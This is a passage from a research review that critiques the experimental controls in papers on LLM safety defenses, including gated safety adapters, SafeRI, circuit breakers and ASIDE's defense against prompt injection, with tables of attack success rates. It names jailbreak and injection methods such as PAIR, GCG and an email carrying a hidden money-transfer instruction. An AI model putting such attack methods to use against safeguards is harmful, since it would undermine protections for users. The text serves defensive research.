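The gate may also be just a prompt classifier, since it gives one score per prompt and the team trained it to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. If a separate classifier could switch the same adapter on and off equally well, the useful finding would be that safety adapters should be conditional, and putting the gate inside the model would only save compute. On Gemma, the gate has 664,129 parameters, while Llama Guard 3, an external safety classifier, has about 8 billion.

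The paper compares the gate with two external classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and PromptGuard, but only on how they sort XSTest prompts. It does not test them by letting them switch the adapter and scoring the answers. PromptGuard flagged nearly all the prompts, which the team attributes to its being designed to detect injected instructions. A stronger control would train a small external classifier on the same WildJailbreak labels and connect it to CLEAR's frozen adapter. *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (2026) used this design for reasoning tasks. It trained BERT, a small language model, to choose among the same frozen adapters as the paper's own router, using the same number of labelled examples. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) trained a router for harm-correcting adapters in three configurations, and all three performed similarly, which suggests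 that close integration may matter little.

It's also possible that CLEAR mostly benefits from a weaker adapter, whatever the prompt. The tests on smaller Qwen2.5 models raise this possibility:

| Qwen2.5 model | ASR before | ASR with CLEAR | GSM8K before | GSM8K with CLEAR | Average gate score, unsafe minus safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 22.50% | 0.25% | 31.46% | 32.60% | 0.09 |
| 1.5B | 6.25% | 0.25% | 51.40% | 51.71% | 0.07 |
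| 3B | 15.50% | 0.25% | 63.23% | 62.85% | 0.09 |
| 7B | 29.00% | 2.00% | 82.18% | 82.18% | 0.24 |

In the three smallest models, the gate scored unsafe prompts less than 0.1 higher than safe ones on average. The adapter therefore acted at nearly the same average strength on both, yet ASR fell almost to zero and GSM8K scores barely changed. The gate may still have closed on mathematics problems, which look nothing like the safety prompts. But a constant gate might have done as well, and these tests did not compare the adapter with LoRA.

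A constant gate multiplies the adapter by a fixed number c for every prompt. *Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) varied the strength of an always-on safety adapter this way and found a smooth trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. CLEAR's paper tests LoRA only at full strength. A weaker setting might have preserved more of the model's mathematical ability, with an ASR slightly short of perfect.

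Matching c to the gate's average strength is difficult because that average depends on the mix of prompts. A gate that averages 0.9 on harmful prompts and 0.1 on harmless ones averages 0.5 overall on a balanced set, but 0.18 when one prompt in ten is harmful. It would be safer to try several values of c and check whether any of them matches CLEAR on both scores.

A shuffled gate avoids the choice of c. The researcher records the gate's score for every test prompt, then randomly reassigns each score to a different prompt. The adapter's overall strength stays the same but no longer depends on the prompt's content. If safety and usefulness hold up, matching scores to prompts wasn't contributing much. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) used a random control to measure a related effect in a model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Adapting the most-used quarter of the experts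 gave 30.4% on GSM8K and adapting a random quarter gave 27.9%, so using the routing information added 2.5 points. In any of these tests, the adapter should stay fixed while the gate changes. *Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (Saliencro, Desai and colleagues, 2026) follows this principle, running every routing method on one frozen set of adapters.

### SafeRI and the choice of threshold

A favourable choice of threshold is a limited concern for CLEAR because its adapter's strength varies continuously, and the paper uses a cutoff of 0.5 only to compare the gate with external classifiers. The threshold matters much more in SafeRI, a September 2026 method for models that read both images and text.

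*SafeRI* can switch its adapter on partway through an answer. At every token, a recogniser uses the model's last hidden state to estimate the probability that the answer is about to become unsafe. If this probability exceeds a threshold τ, the adapter is active for the next K tokens, and the count restarts whenever the probability exceeds τ again. Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026) first trained the recogniser to detect the point just before an answer turned harmful. They then froze it and trained a rank-16 adapter to continue from that point with a phrase such as "I should stop here" and a safe response.

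CLEAR's always-on arm uses the same adapter, so it is a nested control. The scores below are averages over five safety tests and three general ones, and higher is better.

| Backbone | Safety: untouched | Safety: SafeRI | Safety: always on | General: untouched | General: SafeRI | General: always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.56 | 88.88 | 89.41 | 67.85 | 67.64 | 60.44 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87.57 | 88.28 | 87.83 | 66.32 | 64.85 | 57.17 |
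| Qwen3.5-2B | 86.54 | 87.70 | 84.68 | 61.05 | 62.21 | 44.82 |
| Llama3.2-Vision-11B | 83.49 | 84.27 | 85.64 | 59.45 | 58.93 | 54.84 |

The gate keeps general ability 4 to 17 points higher than applying this adapter everywhere does. But the adapter learned only to interrupt answers that were going wrong, so running it from the first token of a harmless answer misuses it. The comparison shows that this adapter needs a gate, though an adapter trained for constant use might have done less damage.

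SafeRI's recogniser responds to the answer as well as the prompt. Ma and colleagues tested it on safe and unsafe beginnings of answers to the same prompts. At a threshold of 0.8, it flagged 92% of the unsafe beginnings, and 88.5% of its warnings were correct. However, the safe beginnings refused or redirected the request and the unsafe ones showed willingness to comply, so a recogniser that had only learned to detect compliance would also do well.

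The threshold has a large effect on the result. The team tried five values on Qwen3.5-9B and measured the average change from the untouched model over five benchmarks:

| Threshold τ | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change, points | −1.17 | −0.48 | −0.45 | +1.46 | +0.89 |

Three of the five settings of the threshold τ made the model worse than no intervention. The team chose 0.8, and its gain of 1.46 exactly matches the main results for those five benchmarks. The team therefore chose τ on the same scores it reports as the outcome, which makes the gain look larger than it would on new tests. Choosing τ on a separate set of prompts would have helped. The always-on arm had no equivalent search over strengths. The later section on matched budgets discusses how to compare methods across their whole range of settings.

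A threshold that works well may also stop working when the model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that as little as 25 steps of LoRA training shifted the error rates of a frozen safety classifier that read the model's hidden states, and that training on safety data did more damage than training on general data. SafeRI has a similar problem within a single answer, because its recogniser learned from the backbone with the adapter off but has to classify hidden states that the adapter has altered once it is on.

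Changing the window length K gave stranger results. With windows of 4, 8 and 12 tokens, the safety average was 88.84, 88.88 and 86.54, and the general average was 65.00, 67.64 and 67.07, respectively. The 12-token window lost the whole safety gain, although leaving the adapter on permanently gave the highest safety score. Ma and colleagues suggest that a long window can disturb an answer that has already been corrected, but this doesn't explain why the permanently active adapter did so well. Retraining with three seeds changed the safety average by only about 0.1 points, so training noise is an unlikely cause.

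The adapter's position mattered less. Placing it in the first five layers raised the safety average by 1.71 points, and placing it in the middle or last five raised it by 2.32. General ability changed by less than half a point in every case.

SafeRI also did little against PAIR, an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the harmful request. ASR after ten attempts fell only from 25.31% to 24.06%. The paper reports no always-on result for PAIR, so it isn't clear whether the adapter is weak against the attack or the recogniser fails to switch it on.

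## Circuit breakers, Focus and ASIDE: unequal, equal and zero added parameters

CLEAR and its LoRA control used adapters of the same size. If one method in a comparison trains many more parameters than the other, it may do better only because training could change more of the model. Three papers show how much one can conclude from matching the number of trained parameters. In the 2024 circuit-breaker paper, the tested method trained roughly a hundred times as many parameters as its largest control. Focus, a new form of attention, trained almost exactly as many as its LoRA control. ASIDE changes how a model represents its input and adds no parameters.

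### Circuit breakers and a much smaller control

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, wanted to stop a model from completing a harmful answer even after an attack had got past its refusals. Their method, Representation Rerouting, changes the hidden states that the model produces while it reads or writes harmful text. The team kept one frozen copy of the model and attached LoRA adapters to another. For harmful text x_s, the adapters learned to minimise

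max(0, cos(h(x_s), h′(x_s)))

where h is the original hidden state and h′ is the adapted one. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so this loss pushes the adapted state away from the original until the two are unrelated. For ordinary text x_r, the adapters learned to minimise the distance

‖h(x_r) − h′(x_r)‖

which keeps the model's normal behaviour in place. Training began with all the weight on the first loss and ended with equal weight on both. Averaged over nine attacks and a test with no attack, ASR fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

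LoRA was part of the tested method here, and the control was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states. Zou and colleagues trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network (MLP), on the same data to recognise states from harmful answers. They left the model unchanged and replaced its answer with a refusal as soon as the probe flagged a token. They set each probe's threshold so that over-refusal on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, was about the same as for the rerouted model. A stricter or looser threshold would have made the probes hard to compare with rerouting. The table gives the over-refusal rates and ASRs as percentages.

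| Model and defence | Over-refusal | No attack | Manual jailbreaks | TAP-T (prompts written by another model) | GCG (optimised text) | Optimised input embeddings | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, untouched | 2.0 | 57.8 | 77.4 | 85.8 | 88.7 | 92.1 | 80.4 |
| Mistral, linear probe | 3.6 | 16.6 | 7.4 | 27.5 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 17.2 |
| Mistral, MLP probe | 3.6 | 12.5 | 5.2 | 26.2 | 14.6 | 13.0 | 14.3 |
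| Mistral, rerouting | 3.4 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 15.7 | 11.2 |
| Llama, untouched | 2.2 | 12.4 | 8.3 | 17.4 | 44.5 | 80.4 | 32.6 |
| Llama, linear probe | 6.2 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 16.8 | 9.0 |
| Llama, MLP probe | 6.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 6.2 | 9.1 | 12.2 | 6.8 |
| Llama, rerouting | 6.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 9.6 | 3.1 |

Each average covers the five ASRs to its left. For Mistral, the paper's averages for the linear probe (19.0) and the untouched model (80.6) don't match its individual scores. Rerouting had the lowest average on both models, though on Mistral the MLP probe did better on two of the five tests.

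The arms had very different numbers of parameters. Both models have hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe has 4,097 parameters. The MLP probe, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, has about 264,000. The adapters covered every linear layer in the first 21 layers of the model. They would have about 27.5 million parameters at rank 16, the setting that *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) later used to retrain circuit breakers.

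The table gives some evidence that size mattered. Replacing the linear probe with the MLP closed about half the gap to rerouting on Mistral and over a third of it on Llama. But a bigger probe can only make better use of what the frozen model already computes, while adapters can change the computation itself, perhaps making harmful states easier to recognise. Enlarging the probe further would therefore not fully test whether size explains the gap.

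### Giving the probe the same adapters

A commenter in a forum discussion of the paper proposed a better control. It would attach exactly the same LoRA adapters to the model, add one linear classification head, and replace the rerouting loss with a classification loss. The loss on ordinary text would stay, so training would minimise

c_s × (classification loss) + c_r × ‖h(x_r) − h′(x_r)‖

where c_s and c_r are the same changing weights as before. The head adds 4,097 parameters to 27.5 million, or about 0.015%. Both arms would then have practically the same number of trainable parameters in the same places, and would differ in what the adapters learned to do with harmful text. If the new probe matched rerouting, the original advantage probably came from training more of the model. If rerouting still won, the case for its objective would be much stronger.

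Another concern in the discussion was the compute needed to run such a probe. If the adapters learned only to classify, they could spoil the model's writing, and the system would have to run the model twice, once with the adapters to check the text and once without them to produce it. The loss on ordinary text should prevent this by keeping the adapted model close to the original. One pass would then be enough, and the adapters could merge into the weights as usual.

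Neither Zou and colleagues nor Assogba and colleagues ran this control. The nearest evidence comes from runs in which Zou and colleagues changed the rerouting loss. Training failed to converge when it pushed harmful states towards one fixed random direction. Pushing them towards a new random direction at each step worked, but the resulting defence was less robust than the one trained with the cosine loss. So a large adapter does not guarantee a good defence, and the objective clearly matters among rerouting methods. These runs don't show how well a classifier with the same adapters would have performed.

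The attacks also favoured the probe. GCG and the embedding attack use the model's internals to search for an input that works. That search ran through the defended model when the defence was rerouting, but Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker did not know about the probe or try to fool it. Rerouting still won most of these comparisons, so its real advantage may be larger than the table shows. A run with shared adapters should let the attacker target the classification head too.

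Training length needs the same attention as size. Zou and colleagues trained for 150 steps. Assogba and colleagues, whose own defence is a form of steering, retrained circuit breakers on four other models. They used 500 steps because, in their preliminary runs, these models needed longer training than the original paper claimed. Even so, fluency fell close to zero on every model except Llama-3.1-8B.

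There are two reasons to be cautious about calling this a failed replication. Assogba and colleagues scored fluency on answers to harmful requests, which circuit breakers should disrupt. They also kept the original choice of layers 10 and 20 on models with 26 to 42 layers, so the adapters acted at quite different relative depths. Some of the poor result may therefore be a tuning problem. In the shared-adapter probe, 150 steps could similarly be plenty for a classifier and too few for rerouting, or the reverse, so each arm would need its own search over training length, even with identical adapters.

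### Focus: the same size as LoRA

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Composing Sparse Attention via Learned Grouping*, matched the parameter count almost exactly. Their method, Focus, is meant to make attention cheaper on long texts. In ordinary attention, every token i computes a score q_i · k_j with every earlier token j, and the score determines how much information passes between them. Focus sorts tokens into a few learned groups and changes the score for distant pairs to

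s_ij = (q_i · k_j) × σ(λ g_i · g_j)

where g_i describes which groups token i belongs to, λ is a constant, and σ squeezes its input to a number between 0 and 1. Pairs within a local window, 128 tokens by default, keep their ordinary score. As printed, the formula only halves the score of a distant pair with no group in common, since σ(0) is a half. The real saving comes when the trained model runs, because each token then keeps only its strongest groups and skips distant tokens that share none of them.

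The original weights stay frozen. Focus trains only the vectors that define the groups and a projection that places each token among them. For GPT-2, with 12 layers, hidden states of 768 numbers, 16 dimensions for grouping and four groups, this comes to

12 × (768 × 16 + 4 × 16) = 148,224 parameters.

A rank-4 LoRA adapter had 147,000 parameters. The team trained both on PG-19, a collection of books, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. They also ran four tests of general ability, and the last four columns give the change in each score from the untouched model, in percentage points.

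| GPT-2 (124M) | Trained parameters | Perplexity | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0 | 42.8 | – | – | – | – |
| Focus | 148,000 | 34.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 147,000 | 31.6 | −0.4 | −1.6 | −2.1 | −0.5 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 590,000 | 31.2 | −0.3 | −1.6 | −1.5 | −0.4 |

This does rule out parameter count as the cause of LoRA's losses. Focus did no measurable damage with the same number of parameters as the smaller LoRA adapter, and the larger adapter, with four times as many, did no more damage than the smaller one.

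But LoRA at rank 4 learned the books better than Focus did, reducing perplexity by 11.2 compared with 8.6. Measured by the logarithm of perplexity, which training minimises, LoRA learned about 35% more. An adapter that changes a model more will often disturb more of its other abilities, and this trade-off also affects comparisons with full fine-tuning. The team could have saved the LoRA adapter at intervals during training and tested the version that matched Focus's perplexity of 34.2. If that version still lost two points on LAMBADA, Focus would have a real advantage in preserving ability.

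### Alignment preservation on Mistral

The second comparison is more directly relevant to safety. Yao and colleagues adapted Mistral-7B-Instruct, which already follows instructions, and tested whether the adaptation undid its alignment. They measured this with TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether a model prefers true answers to popular misconceptions. They trained Focus once and LoRA at three learning rates, with 2,000 steps per run.

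| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Trained parameters | Perplexity | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0 | 17.9 | 39.7 | 74.4 | 77.2 | 69.1 |
| Focus | 2.1 million | 18.0 | 40.0 | 74.4 | 77.2 | 69.1 |
| LoRA, rate 0.00001 | 1.7 million | 16.1 | 40.1 | 72.6 | 76.4 | 69.1 |
| LoRA, rate 0.00005 | 1.7 million | 17.9 | 33.3 | 63.9 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| LoRA, rate 0.0001 | 1.7 million | 20.8 | 28.5 | 31.2 | 31.6 | 16.4 |

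At the lowest learning rate, LoRA's TruthfulQA score rose by 0.4 points, slightly more than with Focus, although the paper's introduction claims that LoRA degraded alignment scores at every rate. Both gains amount to two or three questions out of 817, so neither means much.

Focus learned nothing about the target text in this experiment, since its perplexity went from 17.9 to 18.0. A method that leaves a model almost unchanged will leave its alignment almost unchanged too, and the untouched model does just as well without any training. Only LoRA at the lowest rate learned the target. It lost 1.8 points on HellaSwag and 0.8 on ARC-Easy, and nothing on LAMBADA or TruthfulQA. This is the best result in the table for a developer who wants to adapt an aligned model to new text.

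Yao and colleagues designed Focus mainly for speed, and a faster model that is otherwise unchanged would be useful. The natural control for the speed claim is the untouched model with full attention. LoRA doesn't make a model faster, so the comparison with LoRA is relevant only to the claim about preserving abilities.

The other two LoRA runs look badly trained. At the highest learning rate, 0.0001, perplexity on the target got worse, so training failed at its objective. That rate is ordinary for LoRA. Assogba and colleagues used 0.0001 to 0.0003 for their circuit breakers, though for only 500 steps. The collapse therefore suggests a problem elsewhere in the LoRA set-up, such as the scaling constant or batch size. The lowest of the three rates worked best, so a still lower one might have preserved more.

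Judging by their parameter counts, both LoRA controls seem to have adapted only attention. On Mistral, 1.7 million parameters is consistent with a rank-4 adapter on two of the attention matrices in each layer, and the GPT-2 count is also too small to include the MLPs. The larger Safin-1 control has the same weakness. Matching the parameter counts made the arms equal in size, but the placement of the LoRA adapters was still questionable.

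The ability tests may also have barely used Focus. Many questions in HellaSwag, ARC-Easy, PIQA and LAMBADA are shorter than 128 tokens, so with the default window every pair of tokens would keep its ordinary score. The model would then compute the same answers as it does without Focus, which would explain why so many scores matched to the decimal. TruthfulQA, the only score that changed on Mistral, is often run with several worked examples before each question, which makes the prompt longer.

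Mistral 7B did somewhat worse with Focus on the longer tests. Given eight worked examples before each problem, it solved 39.3% of the GSM8K mathematics problems with Focus and 40.6% without it. Its perplexity on books rose from 10.8 to 11.6. The GSM8K difference is small enough to be chance, but that test did exercise the new attention. A convincing test of alignment preservation would use long prompts and measure ASR and over-refusal as well as truthfulness, since a model can do well on TruthfulQA and still comply with harmful requests.

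### ASIDE: a rotation with no parameters

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of counting parameters because its change adds none. It addresses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text that the model should only process. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise some emails, one of which contains an instruction to transfer money. A standard model represents each word the same way whether it comes from the user or from the email, so it has to infer from context which instructions to follow.

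With ASIDE, the surrounding software labels each piece of input as instruction or data. The model looks up the usual embedding for every token, the list of numbers that represents it at the first layer, and rotates the embedding by 90 degrees if the token is data:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

The rotated embedding has the same length as the original and is at right angles to it, since x₁ × (−x₂) + x₂ × x₁ = 0 for each pair. The rotation stays fixed during training, but the model needs further training to learn what rotated tokens mean.

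Zverev and colleagues fully fine-tuned three versions of each of six pretrained models on the same 51,800 ordinary instruction-following examples, with no safety data. The first version had the standard architecture, with special tokens marking the instruction and data blocks and a prompt explaining which was which. The second used ISE, an earlier method that adds a learned vector to each token's embedding according to the token's role. The third used ASIDE. For each version, the team searched the same 16 combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up and kept the one with the lowest validation loss.

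The table shows percentages averaged over the six models. Lower is better in every row except the last, which shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of GPT-3.5.

| Test | Standard | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, injections in text | 14.7 | 12.3 | 4.9 |
| BIPIA, injections in code | 15.4 | 14.6 | 8.7 |
| StruQ, in-domain | 45.6 | 46.2 | 28.1 |
| StruQ, out-of-domain | 45.0 | 50.8 | 36.0 |
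| TensorTrust | 45.2 | 46.9 | 36.6 |
| Gandalf | 56.1 | 52.8 | 46.7 |
| Purple | 73.1 | 75.4 | 70.3 |
| RuLES | 72.1 | 75.3 | 72.1 |
| AlpacaEval (higher is better) | 76.1 | 80.4 | 75.6 |

ASIDE lowered the average ASR on seven of the eight attack sets and made no difference on RuLES. The gains vary a lot between models. On the out-of-domain StruQ attacks, nearly all of the nine-point improvement comes from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, while the other four models barely changed on average. The standard Qwen3 model's results on StruQ also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29.3 points over three runs of the in-domain attacks. The gain on BIPIA's text injections is more dependable because ASR fell for all six models.

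Mistral's result is harder to interpret, because a model that follows fewer instructions will also follow fewer injected ones. On a separate set of tasks, the standard version carried out 45.0% of its instructions and the ASIDE version only 25.3%. Zverev and colleagues attribute the drop to a brittle metric, and Mistral's AlpacaEval score did rise slightly with ASIDE, from 44.3 to 45.4. Qwen3 doesn't have this problem, since it carried out more instructions with ASIDE than without.

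ISE is a useful extra control. Like ASIDE, it marks each token's role in a way that an attacker's text cannot forge, and it has a few more trainable parameters than ASIDE. If role labels alone were enough, ISE should have done about as well as ASIDE. On average, it resisted most of these attacks no better than the standard version did, which suggests that the form of the signal matters. Poor training is an unlikely explanation, because ISE scored highest on AlpacaEval.

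ASIDE also tests whether the trained model uses the rotation. In 1,000 prompts with an injected instruction, removing the rotation from only the injected words made the model obey the injection almost twice as often. Among Qwen3 models trained with eight different rotation angles, the one at 90 degrees best separated instructions from data. Both results support the same explanation as the main comparison.

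### When a LoRA arm would add nothing

The standard version is the right control for ASIDE because it has the same number of parameters and was trained on the same data with the same tuning search, but without the rotation. Setting the rotation to zero degrees gives ASIDE the same architecture as the standard model, so the control is nested, like CLEAR with its gate held open. Here, both arms were trained in full.

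Adding a LoRA arm to this experiment would not strengthen the case. Full fine-tuning can reach any weights that LoRA can reach on the standard model, so the standard arm already covers what an adapter could represent. If the LoRA arm did worse than ASIDE, the cause might be the missing rotation or the adapter's smaller size, so the comparison would be harder to interpret than the existing one. A larger adapter would not help either, because extra parameters cannot supply the information about the input that ASIDE adds. In a standard model, the word "transfer" enters the first layer as the same list of numbers whether the user or an email wrote it, and no choice of weights can change that.

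LoRA would be the right control if a team trained ASIDE itself through LoRA, perhaps to save memory. Both arms should then use the same adapter, and only one should have the rotation. A LoRA arm would also help a developer find out whether safety training could make an ordinary model resist injections as well as ASIDE does. That arm's training data would need to include examples of injections, which ASIDE's did not, so the experiment would compare two defenses. Measuring the effect of the rotation would still require the original control.

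## AxBench: steering methods against LoRA

ASIDE applies one fixed rotation to a model's input. Steering edits the hidden states in later layers, in a direction chosen for a particular behaviour. The simplest version adds a vector to the hidden state h of each token at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here v might be the average hidden state over honest answers minus the average over dishonest ones, and α sets the strength of the edit. The model's weights don't change. The case for steering is that models seem to represent many concepts as directions in their hidden states. If so, editing the right direction should change a behaviour with far fewer parameters than weight training and less damage to everything else. LoRA is a natural control for this claim. The two approaches can overlap, as in circuit breakers, where LoRA adapters learn to shift hidden states.

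### Finding a direction or learning an edit

One source of directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that describes each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a list of many thousands. An encoder computes how active each feature is, z, and a decoder rebuilds the hidden state from them as ĥ. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of active features, so the network learns to rebuild h from as few as it can. Each feature has its own direction, which researchers can add to the hidden state to steer the model. The training text has no labels, so somebody has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for. Usually a language model writes the labels.

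Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) instead learns the edit from examples of the desired behaviour. Its main version, LoReFT, computes

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The r rows of R pick out r directions at right angles to one another. Rh is the hidden state's current position along those directions, and Wh + b is a learned target. The edit replaces Rh with Wh + b and leaves the rest of h unchanged. The 2024 paper *ReFT*, by many of the researchers who later built AxBench, claimed that its method matched or beat LoRA with 15 to 65 times fewer parameters.

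A rank-r edit to the hidden state has about as many parameters as a rank-r LoRA adapter on one square matrix of the same width, so hidden-state edits use fewer parameters mostly because they are made in fewer places. In Llama-3.1-8B, rank-1 edits after all 32 layers have 32 × (2 × 4096 + 1) = 262,176 parameters in total, about a tenth as many as a rank-1 LoRA adapter on all the weight matrices.

### The AxBench comparison

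*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of two layers per model, it used 500 concepts drawn from SAE feature labels, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment". For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary ones. The steered model then had to answer everyday instructions while including the concept.

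GPT-4o-mini also judged the answers, giving 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which is zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent, relevant answer that mentions the concept awkwardly scores 1.5, and one that leaves it out scores 0. The table averages the two concept lists for each model.

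| Method | What it changes | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Text before the instruction | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Hidden states at four layers | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | One attention matrix at four layers | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | One learned vector at one layer | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | One averaged vector at one layer | 0.24 | 0.24 |
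| SAE | One feature's direction at one layer | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labels | One feature's direction at one layer | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Prompting scored highest overall (0.89), followed by the three fine-tuning methods: LoReFT (0.74), full fine-tuning (0.68) and LoRA (0.62). AxBench tested full fine-tuning only on the 2B model and only for 20 concepts. Prompting led only on the 9B model and tied with LoReFT on the 2B model.

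AxBench is strong evidence that steering with an off-the-shelf SAE feature is a poor way to make a model talk about something, but weaker evidence about safety. None of the instructions came from an attacker, and a prompt that reliably makes a model mention rental equipment may stop working when a user argues against it. AxBench also did little to test for side effects. The relevance score measures only whether an answer is on the right topic, so a model could lose much of its mathematical ability and still score well.

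### How each arm was tuned

Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it edits hidden states, so its result against LoRA bears directly on the claim for steering. Both methods trained on the same 72 positive responses and acted at the same four layers, and LoReFT scored higher on both models. But the LoRA control was narrow, because Wu and colleagues put the adapter only on the matrix that produces each attention layer's output. It did not cover the MLPs, which Thinking Machines found important for LoRA. LoRA's score also fell on the larger model, while LoReFT's rose. A LoRA adapter across all the layers might have matched LoReFT.

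AxBench tuned the strength of the one-vector steering methods, which gave them an advantage over LoRA. For each concept, it tried 14 strengths on five instructions and scored the best one on five others, while LoRA ran only at full strength. But AxBench chose ReFT-r1's training settings, such as its learning rate, by how well the vector detected a concept in text, and those settings may not be the best for steering. It tuned the settings of all the trained methods on only ten concepts, which were also among the 500.

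ReFT-r1, which uses a single learned vector, did about as well as this LoRA arm in the earlier layers but worse in the later ones, a difference the averages don't show. With the concept lists for the earlier layers, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 and 0.630 on the two models, while LoRA scored 0.637 and 0.602. With the lists for the later layers, ReFT-r1 scored 0.509 and 0.401, while LoRA scored 0.641 and 0.580.

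### The reply on behalf of sparse autoencoders

Jørgensen and Hansen argue in *Steering LLMs?* (2026) that AxBench gave SAE features bad labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and looked for SAE features that were active on posts with a given tag. They dropped rare tags, removed features that seemed unlikely to influence the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. On Gemma-2-9B, steering with these features scored about as well as the LoRA reference on several forums, but prompting still did better.

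The two methods received different supervision. LoRA was trained on 72 examples of each concept and had to learn all 500 concepts on a list. The SAE method could search 131,000 features for good matches to the tags in a large collection of posts, and tags without a good match were dropped from the test. LoRA's average would probably rise too if only its best 50 concepts counted.

Labels alone don't seem to explain the improvement. When Wu and colleagues used their 144 labelled examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept, the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. They kept the concept fixed and changed only the feature, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen chose both. Jørgensen and Hansen also present setting a separate strength for each feature as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues had already selected a strength for each concept.

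Jørgensen and Hansen reused LoRA's 2025 score, which came from different concepts and layers, instead of rerunning LoRA. They did rerun prompting, and its score rose on the new concepts, perhaps because a label like "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than many of the old labels. LoRA might also score higher if it were trained on the new concepts, and the reported near-tie could then disappear.

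However, when the judge scored only the presence of the concept, the new concepts helped SAE steering more than prompting. SAE steering had been far behind with the old labels but nearly caught up with the new ones. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original labels, and the pipeline worked at a layer that was not used to develop it. I think AxBench underrated SAE features, but these results do not show that they match LoRA. To test that, one could train LoRA on the same 50 tags, with examples written as in AxBench, and choose the adapter's strength for each tag in the same way.

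### Re-tuning ReFT

A poorly tuned steering method can mislead as much as a poorly tuned control. Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *PreFT*, found three problems with the original ReFT set-up:

- The original edit began with random values, so it disturbed the model before learning anything. The new version of LoReFT starts with W = R and b = 0, which makes the edit exactly zero, as in a fresh LoRA adapter.
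- The size of the first training step grew with the rank. Each of the r directions moves by about the same amount, so the whole edit moves by an amount proportional to √r. Multiplying the edit by 1/√r cancels this growth.
- The original method edited only a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt. The re-tuned version can edit every token, including those the model generates, as LoRA does.

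They trained the old and new versions on 50,000 instruction-following examples at ranks from 1 to 32. With the new set-up, nearly the same learning rate was best at every rank. Raising the rank also reliably improved LoReFT, which it had not done with the old version. Earlier comparisons may therefore have understated what ReFT could do.

For the comparison with LoRA, the team used a simpler version called DiReFT:

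h′ = h + Bᵀ(Ah + b)

Apart from the added b, DiReFT applies LoRA's low-rank update directly to the hidden state instead of to a weight matrix. Steering and weight training therefore differ here mainly in where the low-rank change goes. One practical difference is that LoRA can merge into an existing matrix, while DiReFT adds a small operation to the running model.

Lanpouthakoun and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama base models, searched over learning rates for each arm, and tested instruction following, general knowledge and mathematics. The table gives the combined scores when every token is edited. The parameter counts, in millions, are calculated from the models' dimensions.

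| Method | Parameters, 1B model | Score, 1B | Parameters, 8B model | Score, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiReFT, rank 1 | 0.07 | 16.67 | 0.26 | 46.41 |
| DiReFT, rank 4 | 0.26 | 16.48 | 1.0 | 50.60 |
| DiReFT, rank 16 | 1.0 | 17.50 | 4.2 | 52.72 |
| DiReFT, rank 64 | 4.2 | 18.60 | 16.8 | 52.25 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.7 | 17.70 | 2.6 | 49.58 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 2.8 | 18.99 | 10.5 | 48.87 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 11.3 | 18.14 | 41.9 | 51.31 |
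| LoRA, rank 64 | 45.1 | 19.63 | 167.8 | 49.66 |

On the 8B model, DiReFT at rank 16 beat every LoRA adapter while using a tenth as many parameters as the best one. On the 1B model, LoRA was slightly ahead at similar parameter counts. LoRA was applied here to the attention and MLP matrices in every layer, so it was a much better control than the one in AxBench. The re-tuned ReFT roughly matched it.

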